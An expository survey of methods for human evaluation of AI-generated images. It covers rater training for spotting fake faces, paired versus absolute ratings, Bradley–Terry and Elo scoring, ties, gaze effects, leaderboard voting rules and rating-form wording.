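A lesson on the flaws of generated images can make raters more perceptive, but it can also make them more suspicious. In Geissler and colleagues' experiment, the group that saw the illustrated list recognised 13 percentage points more fakes than the control group, but also called 20.0% of the photographs fake, compared with 16.0%. Calculated from these group averages, sensitivity rose from 1.28 to 1.49 and bias fell from 0.35 to 0.09. The rise in sensitivity alone would have increased the share of fakes recognised from 61% to about 65%, while the shift in bias alone would have increased it to about 71%. Most of the gain therefore came from a greater readiness to answer "fake". Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people distrust real images, but their statistical test was inconclusive, and its interval included a loss of up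 to 9 points.

Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, found the same side effect on a smaller scale. They gave half of their 184 participants a lesson midway through the test and the other half a five-minute coffee break. After the lesson, the trained group generally did better than the control group, mainly because it recognised more generated faces, but it also misjudged more real ones.

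Training can improve raters' detection a lot and still leave them unable to tell generated faces from photographs. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested faces from StyleGAN3, a 2021 successor to StyleGAN. The training took about five minutes and combined examples of flaws, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth, with ten practice faces and feedback. Among ordinary participants, untrained people recognised 31% of the generated faces and trained people 51%. But average sensitivity rose only from −0.49 to −0.07, which is no better than chance. The negative starting value means untrained people called photographs fake more often than they did generated faces, a clear case of the hyperrealism that HYPE's 50.7% failed to establish. Trained people also took almost twice as long to answer, 3.0 seconds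 instead of 1.6, so some of the benefit may come from looking longer.

The same training helped super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, about as much, raising their average sensitivity from 0.02 to 0.74. If a study needs perceptive raters, choosing the right people may therefore matter as much as training them.

Some training improves judgments of photographs too. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), an expert taught 32 US intelligence analysts for 30 minutes and warned them against relying on any single clue. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because the analysts correctly identified more of the real images. The estimated gain on real images was 14.2 points, but with so few analysts the confidence interval was wide, from 0.7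 to 27.7. Half of the analysts saw one set of images before the lesson and another after it, and the rest saw the sets in reverse order, so easier images can't explain the improvement. But every analyst had the lesson, so some or all of the gain may have come from having already judged 40 images.

### Training people to reverse their first impressions

People who do worse than chance have noticed a real difference but misread it. Two recent programmes build on this. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught people to look at overall impressions of a face instead of local errors, using six qualities that included symmetry, attractiveness and memorability. StyleGAN faces tend to be more symmetrical and attractive than real ones, and untrained people often take this as a sign that a face is real.

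All 45 participants improved, and their average accuracy nearly doubled, so they must have started at around half right or lower. A separate group that took the test twice without training showed that practice did not explain the gain. A Canadian team repeated the experiment, and MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that accuracy rose by nearly 30 per cent in less than an hour of training and that people also became faster. Gray and colleagues saw a slowdown instead, perhaps because searching for errors takes longer than forming an overall impression.

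The other programme, DISCERN-AI, takes 15 to 20 minutes. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), it teaches people that well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces are more likely to be generated, that memorable faces are more likely to be real, and that smooth skin and smiles don't help tell the two apart. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 people. On StyleGAN2 faces, untrained participants scored below chance, while trained participants scored above it, recognising more fakes and raising fewer false alarms.

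Both programmes used StyleGAN faces, and the team behind the six qualities has not yet tested its training on other generators, according to the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026). A rule such as "the more symmetrical face is the fake" could fail completely on a generator that produces lopsided faces.

### Does training change which generator looks best?

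When comparing generators, whether raters improve equally for every generator matters more than whether they improve. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained 524 people and tested each of them on faces from one of five generators. Some watched a five-minute video about flaws in faces from all five generators, then answered ten practice questions, with an explanation after each. The others had a shorter lesson about only the generator they would be tested on. The table gives accuracy on single images, with real and generated images combined.

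| Generator | Before general lesson | After | Before specific lesson | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |

The specific lessons raised accuracy for every generator and left their order unchanged. After the general lesson, the gap between the hardest and easiest generators shrank from 31.5 points to 13.6. GPT-5 and GRAM-HD, a GAN, also changed places, but a difference of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance with 50 to 60 people per group.

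After the general lesson, the combined human error rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5 rose from 12.0% to 18.8% because participants mistook more photographs for generated images. The generator's images were no more convincing than before, and participants still recognised more than 90% of them. A researcher who looked only at the combined error rate would wrongly conclude that the generator had improved.

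The study had no untrained group, so some of the gains may come from practice or from easier images in the second test. This does not affect the comparison between lessons, because both groups saw the same images. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, accuracy fell by 6.8 points with one lesson and rose by 8.0 with the other.

### How long the gains last

The evidence on how long the benefits of training last is mixed. Two weeks after the lessons by Geissler and colleagues, the group with the illustrated list recognised 68.4% of the fakes and the control group 63.5%, a difference that was no longer significant. DISCERN-AI participants were still above chance after 20 days, even with a shortened version of the training. Guo and colleagues tested 342 of their participants again after five months and found no significant decline. That test reused the images from the first day, which people may have remembered,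 but accuracy on new images was similar. With about 34 people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate decline.

If a lab trains raters once and employs them for a year, their skill may change over that time. The lab can check by mixing in images from an older, unchanged generator at regular intervals. Because the generator stays the same, a change in accuracy on those images reflects a change in the raters.

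### Trained or untrained raters

Untrained raters are the right choice for measuring what ordinary viewers notice. If a company wants to know whether customers will find its generated product photographs odd, it will learn little from people who have just studied a list of flaws. Training would also hide hyperrealism, which occurs only in people who have not learned to distrust perfect faces.

But the skill of untrained raters is not fixed. The public sees more generated images every year, and some people recruited online will have taken part in similar studies. Untrained raters in 2019 and 2026 may therefore have different error rates on the same images.

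Trained raters are more useful for finding the remaining flaws. In 2016, researchers could see problems in their own images that most workers missed, and a developer needs to know about those problems to fix them. Training can also reveal differences between generators when untrained raters are at chance with all of them, and it reduces differences between raters that come from prior knowledge. However, the results then depend on what the training covers. Raters taught to check teeth and earrings will penalise generators that get those wrong, and the training will need rewriting when new generators make different mistakes.

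The timing of feedback matters with either kind of rater. If raters get feedback throughout the test, they may start as novices and end as something of an expert, so their scores depend on how many images the test contains. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* avoids this by giving feedback on four practice portraits and none on the 20 scored ones. A study that does give continuous feedback can show the images in random order and report accuracy separately for the first and last few dozen. The 2016 paper doesn't report the difference between the two.

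## Single scores, pairs and larger groups of images

A real-or-fake test does not show which of several images people prefer. To find that out, researchers can use absolute ratings or paired comparisons, or ask raters to choose the best of a larger group or rank the whole group. Of the 20 papers with human raters in the survey by Otani and colleagues, ten asked for the best of two or more images, nine asked for a ranking, and three asked for scores on a scale of three or five points. Some papers used more than one format.

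The formats differ in how much information each answer gives. Four images form six pairs, so comparing every pair takes six answers. Choosing the best of the four takes one answer and settles the three pairs that include the winner, but not the order of the other three images. Ranking all four settles all six pairs but takes the rater more work. Absolute ratings need one answer per image from each rater, whereas n images form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 images.

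### Absolute ratings or comparisons

Otani and colleagues chose absolute ratings because they wanted results that other researchers could interpret and reuse. A win in a comparison shows only that one image was better than another, which may be because the winner was excellent or because its opponent was poor. Win rates also depend on the opponents, so results from studies with different baselines aren't on a common scale. Researchers could agree on a baseline, but generators improve so quickly that it would soon be out of date.

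The researchers concede that comparing images is usually easier than scoring them, and that raters do it more consistently. Absolute ratings are noisier, so the question and answers need more careful wording.

Single scores from different times are also harder to compare than they seem, because raters' use of the scale depends on the other images in the study. A later study could include the same real photographs and check whether their scores have changed. But comparison studies can also be linked over time, by comparing new images with the same photographs or with images from the same old generator in every study.

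Deng, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer*, argue for forced choice between two images. Style transfer redraws the content of one picture in the style of another, such as a barn in the manner of Hokusai. The researchers combined 12 methods, 12 styles and six content pictures to make 864 images. They argue that forced choice avoids the problem of one rater's 4 being another rater's 3, and that it picks up differences too small to change a rater's score. They left out a "no preference" button so that raters could not give up early on a difficult pair. They based these arguments on earlier research and collected no absolute ratings of their own images, so the study can't show how much more consistent the format made the ratings.

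It does show that pairs become harder to judge when the two images have less in common. In the first stage, raters compared images with the same content and the same style. In the second, they decided, for example, whether the barn was closer to Hokusai's style than a picture of athletes was to Rembrandt's. Other people judged some of the comparisons again, and the team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is read in the same way as alpha. Kappa for overall preference fell from 0.547 in the first stage to 0.416 in the second.

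The first stage produced 72 separate rankings, one for each combination of style and content, so the team needed the harder comparisons to connect them. Absolute ratings would have put all 864 images on one scale directly, if the raters had used the scale consistently.

### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor i, which may be an image or a generator, a positive strength w_i. The probability that i beats j is

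P(i beats j) = w_i ÷ (w_i + w_j)

A generator with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in three quarters of comparisons. Doubling every strength leaves these win rates the same, so only the ratios between strengths matter. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

The formula can also compare generators that were never compared directly. Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four, and B beats C in two out of three. Their strengths are then in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, and A should beat C in 6 comparisons out of 7. This partly answers the objection about outdated baselines, because a chain of comparisons can link a generator from 2023 to one from 2026. The method works only if the chain has no gaps and the formula holds at every link.

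Leaderboards usually report strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A rating is a constant plus 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength. A model with a 400-point lead has 10 to 1 odds of winning a comparison, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons.

Deng and colleagues used a related method called Rank Centrality. It models a random walk between images, in which a step is more likely to lead to an image that beat the current one. An image's score is the share of time the walk spends on it. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, these shares are proportional to the images' strengths.

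Both methods place all competitors on a single scale, so neither can represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Cycles could occur when the images differ in several qualities and raters attend to a different one in each pair.

For larger groups, the natural extension divides each strength by the total for the group:

P(i is chosen as best) = w_i ÷ (sum of the strengths of all images shown)

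A ranking is then a series of such choices. The rater picks the best image, then the best of the rest, and so on.

The extension assumes that the odds of raters choosing one image over another stay the same whatever else is on the screen. This is doubtful when some of the images resemble each other. Suppose raters are evenly split between a watercolour and a photograph. If a near-copy of the watercolour is added, the formula predicts a third of the choices for each image. But the two watercolours would probably split the original's half of the choices, leaving the photograph with about 50%.

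### When the format changes the winner

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences in taste also cause problems. In the study, 28 creative professionals judged work from AI models at three stages of a project, from first ideas to final corrections. For each prompt, they saw the outputs of four models in all six possible pairs and had to choose one from each pair. They then rated every output from 1 to 5 on three qualities. The table shows the results for first ideas in brand design.

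| Model | Pairs won | First places | Prompt adherence | Usability | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 63% | 33.3% | 4.26 | 4.07 | 4.14 |
| Flux 2 Max | 50% | 16.7% | 3.81 | 3.57 | 3.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 49% | 38.1% | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.52 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 38% | 11.9% | 3.55 | 3.24 | 3.17 |

The figures in the "first places" column are almost certainly each model's share of first places, although the paper calls these pairwise win rates too. They add up to 100%, while the pairwise win rates of four models must add up to 200%.

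GPT Image 1.5 leads in pairs and on all three scales, but Gemini took more first places. The shares correspond to 16 first places for Gemini and 14 for GPT Image 1.5 out of 42 rounds, so Gemini's lead could easily be luck. The gap between Gemini's first-place and pairwise results is harder to attribute to luck. From the first-place shares, the formula predicts that Gemini would win 66% of its pairs, but it won 49%. If a first place means winning all three pairs in a round, Gemini won about 14 of its 78 comparisons (18%) in the other 26 rounds, while GPT Image 1.5 won about 44% in the rounds where it did not come first. The professionals apparently either liked Gemini's images a lot or disliked them.

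Which result matters depends on how the images will be used. A designer who asks four models for ideas and keeps one will care about how often each model's image ranks first. A company that will show a single image to everybody has more reason to look at pairwise comparisons or average ratings.

The ratings also help to explain the choices. For first ideas in advertising, GPT Image 1.5 won the most pairs (58%). It had the highest average rating for prompt adherence (3.50) but the lowest for visual appeal (2.93). With only the forced choices, researchers might have concluded that its pictures were the most attractive. However, the professionals gave their ratings after making the comparisons and seeing the ranking that their choices implied, so the ratings were not independent of the choices.

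### Pairs and fours in the Delft study

Rahman's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *How can crowdsourced workers effectively rate artwork images produced by Generative Adversarial Network transformers?* (2022), compared choosing between two images with choosing among four. The images were 256 landscapes seen from above, 64 from each of four sources. Rahman calls all four sources GANs, but the thesis names no generator for the Satellite images and describes them as training data for Baseline, whose output was then used to train GAN250.

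Rahman asked crowd workers in Britain and the United States to pick the image that was "the most pleasing to the eye". Two surveys had 128 pairs of images, and two had 64 groups of four. Each survey included all 256 images once, and the two surveys in each format grouped them differently. The table shows how many times workers chose an image from each source.

| Source | Pairs, survey 1 | Pairs, survey 2 | Fours, survey 1 | Fours, survey 2 |
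|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCDNE | 310 | 239 | 155 | 63 |
| Satellite | 472 | 631 | 598 | 278 |
| Baseline | 649 | 796 | 723 | 358 |
| GAN250 | 617 | 894 | 892 | 453 |
| *Raters* | *16* | *20* | *37* | *18* |

Baseline won the first survey of pairs, but GAN250 won the second and both surveys of fours. The squared correlation between individual images' scores in the two surveys of each format was 0.34 for pairs and 0.82 for fours. Rahman concludes that fours are more consistent and that the format significantly affects the results.

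The second conclusion rests on comparing each source's share of all choices in the two formats, but these shares would differ even if people's preferences were identical. Each source has an image in every group of four, so it could win up to 100% of the choices. In a survey of pairs, it appears in only half of the questions, so it can't win more than 50%. The pair format therefore brings the shares of strong and weak sources closer together.

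The Bradley–Terry formula can estimate how large this effect should be, though Rahman did not check this. In the two surveys of fours combined, GAN250 received 38.2% of the choices, Baseline 30.7%, Satellite 24.9% and TCDNE 6.2%. These shares are the strengths in the extended formula, so GAN250 should beat Baseline in 38.2 ÷ (38.2 + 30.7), or 55.4%, of their pairs, Satellite in 60.6% and TCDNE in 86.1%. If it meets all three equally often, it should win 67.4% of its pairs. It appears in half of all pairs, so it should receive 33.7% of all choices.

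| Source | Fours, combined | Predicted for pairs | Pairs, survey 1 | Pairs, survey 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCDNE | 6.2% | 8.4% | 15.1% | 9.3% |
| Satellite | 24.9% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 24.6% |
| Baseline | 30.7% | 30.5% | 31.7% | 31.1% |
| GAN250 | 38.2% | 33.7% | 30.1% | 34.9% |

In the second survey of pairs, arithmetic explains most of the change at the two extremes. For both TCDNE and GAN250, a gap of about 3 percentage points shrinks to about 1. The prediction is worse for Satellite, which was predicted to gain 2.5 points but did not.

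TCDNE won 30% of its pairs in the first survey of pairs, a result that remains unexplained. The formula gives it only a 20% chance even against Satellite, the weakest of the other three sources, so the mix of opposing sources can't account for the result. The way individual images were paired might explain it, because all 16 workers saw the same 128 pairs. If several of the better TCDNE images happened to be paired with poor ones, every worker would have had the same reason to choose them.

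This also weakens the thesis's significance tests, which treat every choice as independent. In the extreme case, where all workers agree on every pair, TCDNE's win rates of 30% and 19% in the two surveys would each rest on 64 pairs, and the difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors. Chance could also explain the change of winner, since Baseline led the first survey by only 32 choices out of 2,048. Chance would typically shift that lead by about 24 choices if the choices were independent, and by more if they were not.

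The squared correlations are better evidence for groups of four, and their advantage has a plausible explanation. In a pair, an image's score depends on a single opponent. A good image may lose most votes in one survey because it faces a better one, then win nearly all of them in the next. In a group of four, it faces three opponents, whose differences in quality partly average out. But the surveys of fours also had more raters in total (55, compared with 36 for pairs), which would raise the correlation in any format.

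Rahman suggested giving every worker a new grouping of the images, but considered this too demanding to build and analyse. The thesis therefore compares fixed pairs with fixed groups of four, and its result may not hold for studies that draw new pairs for each rater.

The workers preferred pairs to groups of four by more than two to one, and the margin was widest when they were asked which format was less laborious. When they were asked which format let them express their choice more effectively, 30 chose pairs and 24 chose groups of four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two thirds of the respondents had just judged 128 pairs and only ten groups of four, so they may have favoured pairs because they were more used to them.

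### Ties and pairs where both images are bad

A rater who sees no difference between two images can guess, or report a tie if the form allows it. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which raters compared posters, infographics and user interfaces from 11 systems on 61 tasks. The possible answers included "tie" and "both bad", and raters could skip a pair that did not load or that they could not judge. Both answers counted as half a win for each side.

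MOSS-Image, the system that the report introduces, had 293 wins, 100 ties and 64 losses. Its score was therefore

(293 + ½ × 100) ÷ 457 = 75.1%

If the study had discarded ties, the same votes would have given a win rate of 82.1% (293 ÷ 357). If it had counted only outright wins, the rate would have been 64.1%. A win rate is hard to interpret unless the study reports how it treated ties.

Half-wins are simple, but the original Bradley–Terry formula has no place for ties. One extension adds a threshold ν (the Greek letter nu), which is at least 1:

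P(i beats j) = w_i ÷ (w_i + ν × w_j)

The remaining probability goes to ties. With ν = 2, two equal images each win a third of the time and tie the other third. If one image is three times as strong, it wins 60% of comparisons, loses 14% and ties 26%. Ties become rarer as the gap grows, so a tie is evidence that two images are close in strength. Counting ties as half-wins gives the stronger image a score of 73%, below the 75% that the original formula predicts for the same strengths.

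This scoring discards the information in a "both bad" answer. Each system gets half a win whether both posters are excellent or both are illegible, so the final rating can't show whether the best system is any good. Otani and colleagues raise this objection to comparisons in general. A researcher can address it by reporting each system's share of "both bad" answers alongside the ratings.

Forcing a choice can show weak preferences that raters would otherwise report as ties. Suppose raters who must choose pick the better image in 55% of 1,000 such pairs. The split is then about 550 to 450, which is about three standard errors from even. With a tie button, the same pairs give 500 to 500 and the difference disappears. If the raters have no preference, however, forced answers add only noise.

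Graded answers are a compromise between scoring images and simply choosing the better of two. In NVIDIA's software for running pairwise comparisons, raters can prefer either image, strongly prefer it, or declare a tie. They can also mark both as bad or skip the pair. Grading records the strength of a preference, but it shares some of the problems of rating scales, because raters may differ on what counts as "strongly prefer".

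### Position and gaze

Raters who have no preference might click on the same side out of habit. Most studies therefore randomise which image appears on the left, so that over many comparisons the habit doesn't favour one generator.

Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people while they judged 60 pairs each. The participants saw a prompt and two photorealistic images, chose one with the arrow keys, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They had no time limit and took 11 seconds on average. The images' sides were random, and participants chose the left image in 50.1% of the 1,800 trials. If the trials are treated as independent, this rules out a side bias of more than about 2.5 percentage points in this group.

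The image that participants looked at first did not predict their choice either. For most of the trial, they divided their attention almost evenly. In the last second their gaze shifted toward the image they would choose, and in about 80% of trials they were looking at it when they decided. Psychologists call this shift the gaze cascade. Over the whole trial, participants also spent slightly longer on the chosen image, 2.30 seconds compared with 2.13 for the other. A statistical model that used such differences predicted 68% of the choices, even without the final glance.

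These figures can't show whether people look longer at an image because they like it or come to like it because they look longer. The researchers cite earlier evidence that gaze can affect preference, as well as the reverse. If so, an interface that draws attention to one image, for example by loading it first, could win that image some extra votes.

Participants in the study were also unsure of many of their forced choices. On average, they reported low confidence in 9.9 of their 60 choices and high confidence in only 28. When unsure, they switched between the two images more often, 0.38 times a second compared with 0.31. But the number of switches predicts confidence too weakly to justify discarding individual votes. A statistical model that used only this number separated high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, while always guessing "not high" would have been right 55%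 of the time.

The participants were in their twenties on average, did the task in a laboratory and were asked to evaluate each pair carefully. The researchers had also removed images with severe flaws. Crowd workers in a hurry might well show a stronger preference for one side, so there is still reason to randomise which image appears on which side.

### Voting rules of public leaderboards

Public leaderboards for image generators use paired comparisons almost without exception. Their rules differ mainly in who votes and who writes the prompts.

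Anyone can vote on Arena, a site that also ranks chatbots. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a user types a prompt, receives results from two anonymous models, chooses the better result and only then learns the models' names. Users can also compare two models they pick by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models were anonymous count toward the ranking. Arena calculates scores with a Bradley–Terry model.

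Because users write the prompts, some make no sense for an image generator. Arena found people asking for a text-only résumé or a slow camera zoom. It used a language model to filter out about 15% of prompts and recalculated the scores. Scores rose for strong generators and fell for weak ones, as expected if votes on meaningless prompts are close to random. For example, a generator that wins 70% of sensible comparisons would win only 67% if 15% of all votes were random, and its lead would shrink from 147 Elo points to 123.

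A model's rank also depends on the choice of prompts. Arena now publishes rankings for seven categories, and in January 2026 Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall but sixth for portraits. The image leaderboard has also counted comparisons from the site's Agent Mode since October 26, 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under codenames. It publishes a model's score if the company releases the model and the model meets the site's rules. A company can therefore test several versions and release the one with the highest score. If it tests ten equally good versions, the highest of their noisy scores will be on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the released version will look better than it is unless its published score comes from new votes.

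The company Artificial Analysis has moved away from public voting. Its image leaderboard launched in 2024 with more than 45,000 preferences from an arena open to everyone (Hugging Face, *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*). Now only evaluators it has screened can vote (Artificial Analysis, *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*). They see two images from the same prompt in random positions, with short hints about what to look for, and must spend a minimum time with each image before voting. The company writes the prompts, spreads them evenly over types of use and ability, and replaces some every month.

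Under one rule for replacing prompts, the company flags a prompt for retirement if the higher-rated generator's win rate on it is not clearly different from chance. This removes uninformative prompts, but it also removes prompts on which the generators are equally good, so the remaining prompts will tend to exaggerate the differences between generators.

Changing the prompts also makes ratings harder to compare over time. The scale fixes one generator, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1,000 points. If new prompts are harder for that generator than for its rivals, every rival's rating rises even though no generator has improved.

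Differences at the top of the ranking are small. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 ratings of 1,195 and 1,189, each with a margin of 9 points either way. A 6-point lead corresponds to winning 50.9% of comparisons, while the leader's 195-point lead over FLUX.2 [dev] corresponds to winning about 75%. Although each version of GPT Image 2.5 had at least 13,000 votes, the leaderboard gives both a rank range of first to second. Arena reports a similar range, showing the best and worst rank each model could have when the uncertainty in all the scores is taken into account.

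Design Arena builds a ranking of four outputs from pairwise comparisons. The user first compares A with B and C with D, then compares the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other. A fifth comparison decides second and third place. Five comparisons are the fewest that can guarantee a complete order of four items, one fewer than comparing every pair. Each comparison also counts as a vote in a Bradley–Terry model. The procedure relies on the user's preferences being consistent. If they form a cycle, it still produces an order and hides the inconsistency.

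Contra, the freelance network behind *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, also runs tournaments of four, but its public leaderboard updates Elo ratings after every comparison, as chess federations do after games. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if it had the lower rating. Updating this way makes the ratings depend on the order in which votes arrive. It suits chess players, whose strength changes over the years, better than a fixed version of an image generator. Arena and Artificial Analysis instead fit all the votes at once, which gives early and late votes the same weight.

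## Question wording, answer labels and what else is on the screen

Before their main study, Otani and colleagues tested two differently worded rating forms on 200 images with COCO captions. Half were the original photographs, and Stable Diffusion generated the other half from the captions. Mechanical Turk workers rated the images on one of the two forms, both with five possible answers. On the generic form, workers rated general quality using typical labels for such a scale. On the specific form, the alignment labels described more precisely how much of the caption the image matched, and workers rated fidelity by whether the image looked AI-generated or real.

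| Krippendorff's alpha | Generic form | Specific form |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Alignment | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The higher agreement on fidelity can't all be attributed to the labels, because the two forms also asked different questions. Raters judging general quality might consider sharpness, lighting or composition, and a blurry holiday photo can score badly on all three while still being obviously real.

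The pilot's images also suited the new question, because half were real and half generated, and asking about that difference pushes the scores of the two halves apart. On the specific form, the photographs averaged 4.43 and the generated images 2.83. A wider spread of scores raises the disagreement expected by chance, and therefore alpha. If workers had disagreed about each image as much as before, a 34% rise in expected disagreement would have been enough to lift alpha from 0.18 to 0.39. The paper gives no averages for the generic form, so readers can't check how much of the gain came from a wider spread.

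The alignment result is closer to a test of the labels alone, since raters judged how well the image matched the caption on both forms. Even the higher alpha of 0.26 is low, partly because most images matched their captions well (the average ratings were 4.18 and 4.76), which left raters few differences to agree on.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Naturalness of AI-Generated Images*, give an idea of what raters do with a general question. Thirty people recruited on a campus scored 6,049 images from 18 models on three scales from 1 to 5. One scale was for technical quality, such as blur and contrast, and one for "rationality", meaning whether the scene could exist and its layout made sense. The third was for overall naturalness, and a weighted sum of the other two predicted it closely:

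naturalness ≈ 0.145 × technical quality + 0.769 × rationality

One point of rationality therefore counted as much toward naturalness as about five points of technical quality. A rater who must give a single score for naturalness will mostly judge whether the scene makes sense, so the score will mislead a researcher who wanted to measure sharpness. The exact weights are uncertain because the two qualities tend to go together, and technical quality alone had a correlation of 0.86 with naturalness. Each participant also gave all three scores for the same image and may have tried to make them consistent. Chen and colleagues wrote specific labels for every scale but did not compare them with generic ones.

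### Five points or ten

A scale with more points lets raters record finer differences, if they can see them, but the possible gain is small. On a five-point scale, rounding to the nearest whole point adds an error with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29 points. A ten-point scale covering the same range has steps of 0.44 points and a rounding error of 0.13. If raters' scores for the same image already have a standard deviation of 1 point for other reasons, rounding raises it to 1.04 with five answers and to 1.01 with ten, a difference of about 3%.

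Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, tried both ten-point and five-point scales on generated images. Their prompts came in pairs that used the same words in a different order, such as a dog sitting while a cat stands and the reverse. The three annotators found ten points too detailed and hard to use, so the team switched to five. The team then compared each set of ratings with LLMScore, an automatic score in which a language model judges a written description of the image. Across two improved versions of LLMScore, two scales for its output and two sets of 100 images, the five-point ratings had the higher rank correlation with LLMScore in all eight comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.11.

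This is weak evidence for a five-point scale. With 100 images, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.1, and the eight comparisons share the same images and ratings. LLMScore is also a poor standard for comparison, because repeated runs of its two versions on the same images had average correlations of only 0.19 to 0.35 with each other. The annotators' complaint is probably the better reason to avoid a ten-point scale, and the calculation above suggests that doing so loses little.

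### Four templates for the same images

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of rating templates for generated images. It covers only alignment, using images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, its successor SDXL, and Google's Muse and Imagen. About 1,000 of the prompts came from existing collections. The team wrote roughly 1,000 more, mostly with a language model, to test 12 skills such as counting, colour and text rendering. Three raters judged every case. In total, 40 raters filled in about 108,000 forms in 2,675 hours, an average of 89 seconds per form.

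All four templates let raters answer "unsure". The table shows what raters did and how much they agreed. Its figures are averages over the four models or, for side-by-side ratings, over the six pairs of models.

| Template | The rater's task | Alpha, collected prompts | Alpha, skill prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point | Score how consistent the image is with the prompt | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Word by word | Mark each word of the prompt that the image fails to match | 0.76 | 0.69 |
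| Question by question | Answer questions that a program has derived from the prompt | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Side by side | Choose the more consistent of two images | 0.45 | 0.55 |

For the skill prompts, the paper's text puts the side-by-side average at 0.49, but its own table gives the 0.55 shown here.

Agreement was highest on the two detailed templates. A rater who marks words only has to notice that a hat is missing, while a rater giving a single score must also decide whether to deduct one point or two for it. Marking words took about 30 seconds longer per image than using the five-point scale, but it showed the researchers which part of the prompt the model got wrong.

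Scores from the question-by-question template depend on the questions a program generates. For a prompt specifying a scene without cars, the program generated a question about whether there were cars. All four models' images scored 0.87 to 1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with raters who used the five-point scale or marked words, but only 0.5 to 0.67 with raters who answered the questions. Those raters may have answered every question correctly and still produced the lower scores.

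The low agreement on side-by-side ratings is compatible with the usual view, which Otani and colleagues share, that people compare images more consistently than they score them. The alphas measure agreement on different tasks. When raters score single images, part of their agreement comes from easy contrasts between prompts, such as a perfect red motorcycle and a page of illegible text. In a side-by-side rating, both images come from the same prompt and may be almost equally good, so raters can be just as perceptive and still agree less.

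### When the template changes the order of the models

The template changes which model has the lowest average score on the collected prompts. The scores below run from 0 to 1. The last column shows how often raters answered "unsure" when marking words.

| Model | Five-point | Word by word | Question by question | "Unsure" in word ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 43.5% |
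| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 41.1% |
| SDXL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 20.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 13.4% |

Imagen comes last on the five-point scale and in the word ratings. With questions, Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes last by a wide margin.

The "unsure" answers may help to explain this. Raters gave them about three times as often for Imagen's images as for Stable Diffusion 1.5's, although the prompts were the same. If the words themselves had caused the doubt, the rates should have been similar. Perhaps different raters judged the two models, or Imagen's pictures really were harder to judge. If "unsure" lowers an image's score, it would have lowered Imagen's scores more than the other models'. Two other results fit this explanation. "Unsure" rates differed much less between models when raters answered questions (31% to 37%), and on the skill prompts, where the rates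 for word ratings were also fairly close (18% to 26%), Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last on all three of these templates. Wiles and colleagues do not test the explanation.

Some conflicts between templates are due to chance, and a significance test can remove those. Wiles and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between two models' scores on each prompt, ranks the differences by size, ignoring which model did better, and then adds up the ranks in favour of each model. If the models are equally good, the two sums should be about the same. The team called a difference significant only if equally good models would produce one that large less than once in 1,000 tests. The strict threshold makes sense because six pairs of models and four templates require 24 tests for each set of prompts. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of them would come out significant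 by chance if all the models were equally good.

SDXL has the highest average on all three templates in the table above, but its lead over Muse was significant only on the five-point scale. The two models are close to tied in overall alignment quality on these prompts.

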